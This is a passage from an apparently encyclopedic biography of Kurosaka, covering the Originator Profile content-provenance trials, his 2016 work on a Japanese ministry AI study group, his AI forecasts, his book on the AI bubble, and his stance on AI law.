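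Readers still had no convenient way to see any of this. OP CIP released a browser extension in July 2026, but it was for developers, and PPC Land found 67 users on its Chrome page. The version for the general public was still to come. Kurosaka told Nieman Lab that he wanted OP to be "simple enough for even my mom to use", adding that she was 88. OP also doesn't work inside social media apps, where many people first see fake articles.

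The results for advertising were mixed. In a trial that placed signed ads from companies and prefectures on nine news sites, 3.81% of the ads appeared beside unsuitable content, against a national average of 5.44%. All the sites belonged to newspaper companies, which probably explains much of the difference. But 4.72% of the traffic came from bots and other non-human visitors, more than three times the national average of 1.4%. OP CIP suspected that the cause was AI crawler activity during a general election. OP identifies the publisher and the advertiser, but it can't detect whether a visitor is human. The Japanese arm of Integral Ad Science (IAS), whose tools produced these figures, later joined OP CIP, as Media Innovation's *IAS Japan、「Originator Profile技術研究組合」に参画* (2026) reported that October.

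The government began funding OP CIP after the Noto earthquake, according to PPC Land, and the 2025–26 trials were part of a MIC programme against false information. Kurosaka has sat on a MIC working group on digital advertising since 2024, so he advises the ministry on a market that his organisation hopes to serve. He did state his OP CIP post near the start of his submission to the ministry's study group on online information.

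OP was not yet an international standard by autumn 2026. OP CIP had published its specifications and presented them at W3C's annual meeting in Kobe in November 2025, and it hoped to have them standardised within about three years. PPC Land, citing Nieman Lab, reported that W3C had created an OP working group, but W3C minutes from May 2026 describe only a talk to a community group, a forum for early ideas. In September, *《卓越新聞電子報》第 892 期* (2026), a Taiwanese journalism newsletter, still described international adoption as a hope. OP CIP next aims to have 50 major organisations using OP by early 2027. The one-click check that Kurosaka promised will also need browser makers' agreement.

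## Books and public statements on AI

Kurosaka was working on AI policy well before he joined OP CIP. Ministry records show that he was involved by the spring of 2016, more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His 2021 conference biography also mentions AI.

### The 2016 study group on AI networks

From February to June 2016, a policy research institute inside MIC ran a study group on "AI networking" (AIネットワーク化), which meant connecting AI systems to the internet and other networks so that they could work together. MIC's member list includes Kurosaka, along with Jun Murai and many legal scholars, economists and engineers. It gives his affiliation as "consulting fellow" of the institute running the group, rather than Kuwadate or Keio. This post suggests that he was closer to the ministry than most of the outside members were. He left it out of his later profiles.

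The group expected AI to develop in stages, according to the summary of its interim report. AI systems would first help people by working alone, then begin to coordinate with each other, and later extend people's physical and mental abilities. The report had separate chapters on the effects and the risks.

In it, the group, Kurosaka's first known AI panel, also set out eight draft points for a set of principles on AI development. Sanae Takaichi, then the communications minister, took them to a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu that April and proposed that the OECD and other bodies discuss them. The other countries agreed, according to the charter of the group's successor. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) credits Japan with helping to shape the AI principles that the G7, the OECD and the G20 later produced.

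His own part in it is much less clear. MIC's minutes of a meeting on 23 May list him among 17 members present. Satoshi Morinaga, who led an industry project on the subject, spoke about how autonomous AI systems might adjust their behaviour to one another. Noriyuki Yanagawa, a University of Tokyo economist, asked whether AI would take people's jobs. The minutes don't record who said what in the discussion that followed.

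Research on the same theme led to a book, *AIがつなげる社会* ("The society that AI connects", 2017). According to a project summary, *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究*, the book used scenarios to examine jobs, privacy, elections and responsibility for robots' actions. The summary doesn't name the contributors, and Kurosaka doesn't include the book in his profiles, so whether he wrote any of it is unconfirmed.

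After 2016 he seems to have had little to do with the government's main AI panels. The successor council's member list for November 2025 includes Murai and several others from the original group, but not Kurosaka. He also isn't among the eight members of the government's AI Strategy Council listed in 内閣府's *AI戦略会議 構成員名簿*. His own lists of main posts from 2023 and 2025 include no AI panels. Although the 2023 list goes back to 2009, it leaves out even the 2016 group, perhaps because he thought five months too short to mention.

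Not all of Kurosaka's later biographies mention AI. When he spoke at a symposium on digital trust in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Japan Science and Technology Agency's speaker profiles described him instead as an adviser to the telecoms and media industries. This suggests that AI was still a sideline for him, but speakers adapt their biographies to the event, so it doesn't show that he had dropped the subject.

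### Two forecasts from November 2023

Later that year, Kurosaka included two short forecasts about AI in the slides with his spectrum proposals. Their heading, "AIの多層化と民主化", roughly means that AI would come in more layers and reach more people.

One forecast was a "migration" from ChatGPT to AutoGPT. AutoGPT was a free program, released that spring, that fed a language model's output back into the model so it could work towards a goal in steps. If someone wanted a cheap supplier of screws, ChatGPT would give a written answer, while AutoGPT was meant to search for suppliers, compare prices and decide what to do next without a person typing each instruction. It often got stuck in 2023, so the forecast depended on the models getting better.

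Kurosaka was right about the direction of the change. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and other autonomous agents made early scepticism about AI look outdated, and how companies then rushed to use AI everywhere. Kurosaka deserves only moderate credit for foresight, though, because AutoGPT was already famous when he wrote and he didn't say when the change would happen. "Migration" was also slightly the wrong word, since people still use chatbots alongside agents.

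The idea wasn't new to him either. Morinaga's 2016 talk had addressed a harder version of it, in which many autonomous systems with different owners have to work together, such as two companies' purchasing agents agreeing on a price. Kurosaka's slide doesn't address that problem.

He also forecast that the "parameter race" would level off while use of AI spread. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and up to 2023 developers had often advertised new models by their parameter counts.

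AI use has clearly spread. It is harder to check whether model sizes have levelled off, because the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing parameter counts. Kurosaka was arguably right about the levelling-off, since developers found ways to improve their models without making them larger, such as training them on better data or letting them work longer on each problem.

But if he meant that the race for scale in general would ease, he was wrong. Data centre investment accounted for about half of US economic growth by early 2026, according to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026). Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, put the industry's planned data centre spending for 2026 to 2030 at $5 trillion. Some of that spending supports Kurosaka's forecast, because companies need computers to serve a growing number of users as well as to train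 new models. The figures don't separate the two, but they do show that developers kept competing over computing power, whatever happened to parameter counts.

Both forecasts mattered to a panel on radio spectrum because Kurosaka expected AI to move some computing closer to users. The work would be split between "edge AI", on or near the device, and "core AI", in large data centres. The investment figures measure spending on core AI but exclude the small models running in phones, cars and factory cameras, so they can't show whether he was wrong about edge AI.

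### *AIバブルの不都合な真実*

Kurosaka's 352-page book *AIバブルの不都合な真実* ("The inconvenient truth of the AI bubble") came out in September 2025 from Nikkei BP, which had also published his 5G book. The main public account of its argument is the publisher's English abstract, in Japan Book Bank's *The Inconvenient Truths of the AI Bubble*. The abstract is roughly translated sales copy, and one line, "No bubble in history has ever collapsed", must be a mistake for the opposite. The abstract is good evidence of the book's thesis but gives little idea of how Kurosaka supports it.

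The thesis is that the world was clearly in an AI bubble in 2025 and that the bubble will burst. The abstract lists five signs: overheated investment, unclear valuations, excessive expectations, immature systems and confusion "on the ground", presumably in workplaces trying to use AI. It compares them to the dot-com bubble and to a "smartphone bubble" around 2000. Smartphones were rare then, so the second term probably refers to the mobile phone boom.

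Kurosaka's idea of a bubble is broader than the usual one. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an economic bubble as a period when asset prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. Only the investment and valuations on Kurosaka's list are financial in this sense. The other items concern whether AI works as well as people expect and whether they know what to do with it.

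Either kind of trouble can happen without the other. Shares in AI companies could halve while a hospital still finds its AI tool useful, or share prices could hold up while thousands of offices abandon badly chosen software. Kurosaka's list covers both, which makes it a better guide for managers than for investors, but also makes the claim "there is a bubble" harder to test.

The claim that bubbles always burst is less informative than it seems, because people usually call something a bubble only after prices have collapsed, and a boom that ends in steady profits gets another name. The argument therefore depends on showing that AI is a bubble, and the abstract's only evidence is AI's resemblance to past bubbles. The abstract gives no figures and no date by which the collapse should come.

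Kurosaka regards the collapse as useful because it will show which technologies are well established. He expects those who can use AI correctly to survive it, and he doesn't conclude that people should avoid AI. The argument is similar to that of his 5G book, in which disillusionment came before the lasting uses, but this time he seems to have put more weight on how users should prepare.

The book promises to teach readers to tell illusion from reality, judge technology as users rather than investors, separate what they can leave to AI from what "humans must take absolute responsibility for", and find technology that will outlast the crash.

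An insurance company considering an AI system to handle claims, for example, needs to know whether the system still saves time once staff have checked its work, and whether the company could switch suppliers if the seller went bankrupt. An investor wants to know whether the seller will grow. The insurer might let the system summarise medical records but require a named employee to decide whether to refuse a claim, since someone has to answer to the customer. A strength of the book's approach is that this kind of advice is useful whether or not there is a crash.

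The advice in the abstract is for anyone who uses AI. None is for the Japanese government, and the abstract doesn't cover whether Japan should build its own models or data centres. This is a little surprising given how long Kurosaka has spent on government panels, though the publisher was selling the book to business readers.

### The bubble argument in 2026

American Affairs reports that companies closely tied to generative AI produced 80% of the growth of the US stock market across much of 2025. It also reports that the value of seven of them had risen by $16 trillion in three years, to about a third of the value of all listed US companies. A sharp fall would therefore hurt many people who don't think of themselves as AI investors. These figures measure how much there is to lose, but they don't show that the shares are overpriced, which depends on future profits.

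Storm's $5 trillion figure is more relevant. If the data centres and their equipment lasted ten years on average, the owners would have to earn about $500 billion a year beyond running costs to get their money back. Many of the chips will probably need replacing sooner, which raises the figure. AI could be enormously useful and still not bring in that much, especially if competition keeps pushing prices down.

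Storm also argued on technical grounds that adding more data, chips and money cannot lead to machine superintelligence, so the strategy must fail. But models improved a great deal in 2026, and agents now do long pieces of work that they couldn't do when Storm wrote. Superintelligence would require more than that, but investors don't need it to make a profit. The case for a bubble is therefore weaker than it was in 2025 if it relies on AI reaching its limits.

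Kurosaka's argument depends less on such limits. Most people who believed that the internet would change business were right, but many still lost money in the dot-com crash. Better models address his complaint about immature systems, but investors may still have paid too much.

The best reply to him is that demand has grown too. During the dot-com boom many companies had almost no customers, whereas businesses in 2026 were competing to use as much AI as they could. Axios reports that some companies then found AI extraordinary "when aimed precisely" but ruinously expensive when they used it for everything. That could be ordinary learning by customers who will keep paying, but if customers become more careful, AI companies may not get the revenue that their data centres were built to earn.

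In June 2026, nine months after the book came out, Axios was still describing a debate rather than a crash, so Kurosaka's prediction was neither confirmed nor refuted. Axios' account gave more support to his advice to decide what AI should do before buying it, because the companies that ran up huge bills had skipped that step.

### The co-authored book on generative AI

Kurosaka also co-wrote *生成AI時代の教養 技術と未来への21の問い* (roughly, "What an educated person should know in the age of generative AI: 21 questions about technology and the future"), published by 風涛社. His 2025 profile lists the book but not his co-authors or which of the 21 questions he dealt with, so none of the book's answers can safely be attributed to him. The book shows that he was writing about generative AI for general readers as well as for businesses.

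### AI law and AI risk

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, mainly encourages research and use, and doesn't impose fines on AI developers. Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (August 2026), an interview with the law professor Susumu Hirano, noted that Japan still had no law comprehensively regulating AI. Hirano was deputy chair of the 2016 study group and is now vice-chair of its successor. Unlike Kurosaka, he has remained a public voice on AI law.

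Kurosaka's profiles, his slides and the publisher's account of his book contain no position on the Act. His closest statement, from 2023, is about online information. In it he preferred industry rules within a government-backed framework, which would fit Japan's light approach to AI. But his main reason was that governments might use technology to control speech, which isn't a concern with every use of AI. For example, someone who opposes state involvement in newspapers could still want the state to inspect a model that can help people break into computer networks.

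These sources also contain no view from Kurosaka on technical AI safety, meaning work to make sure that AI systems do what people intend, or on catastrophic risks such as humans losing control of AI. The book's point about human responsibility is related, but it concerns who should answer for a decision and assumes that people are still able to make one. Kurosaka may have discussed these risks in a lecture or in the book itself, so the lack of a view here does not show that he dismisses them. His documented concerns are closer to everyday use: whether AI is worth its cost, who is accountable for it, and how people can object when a prediction about them is wrong.
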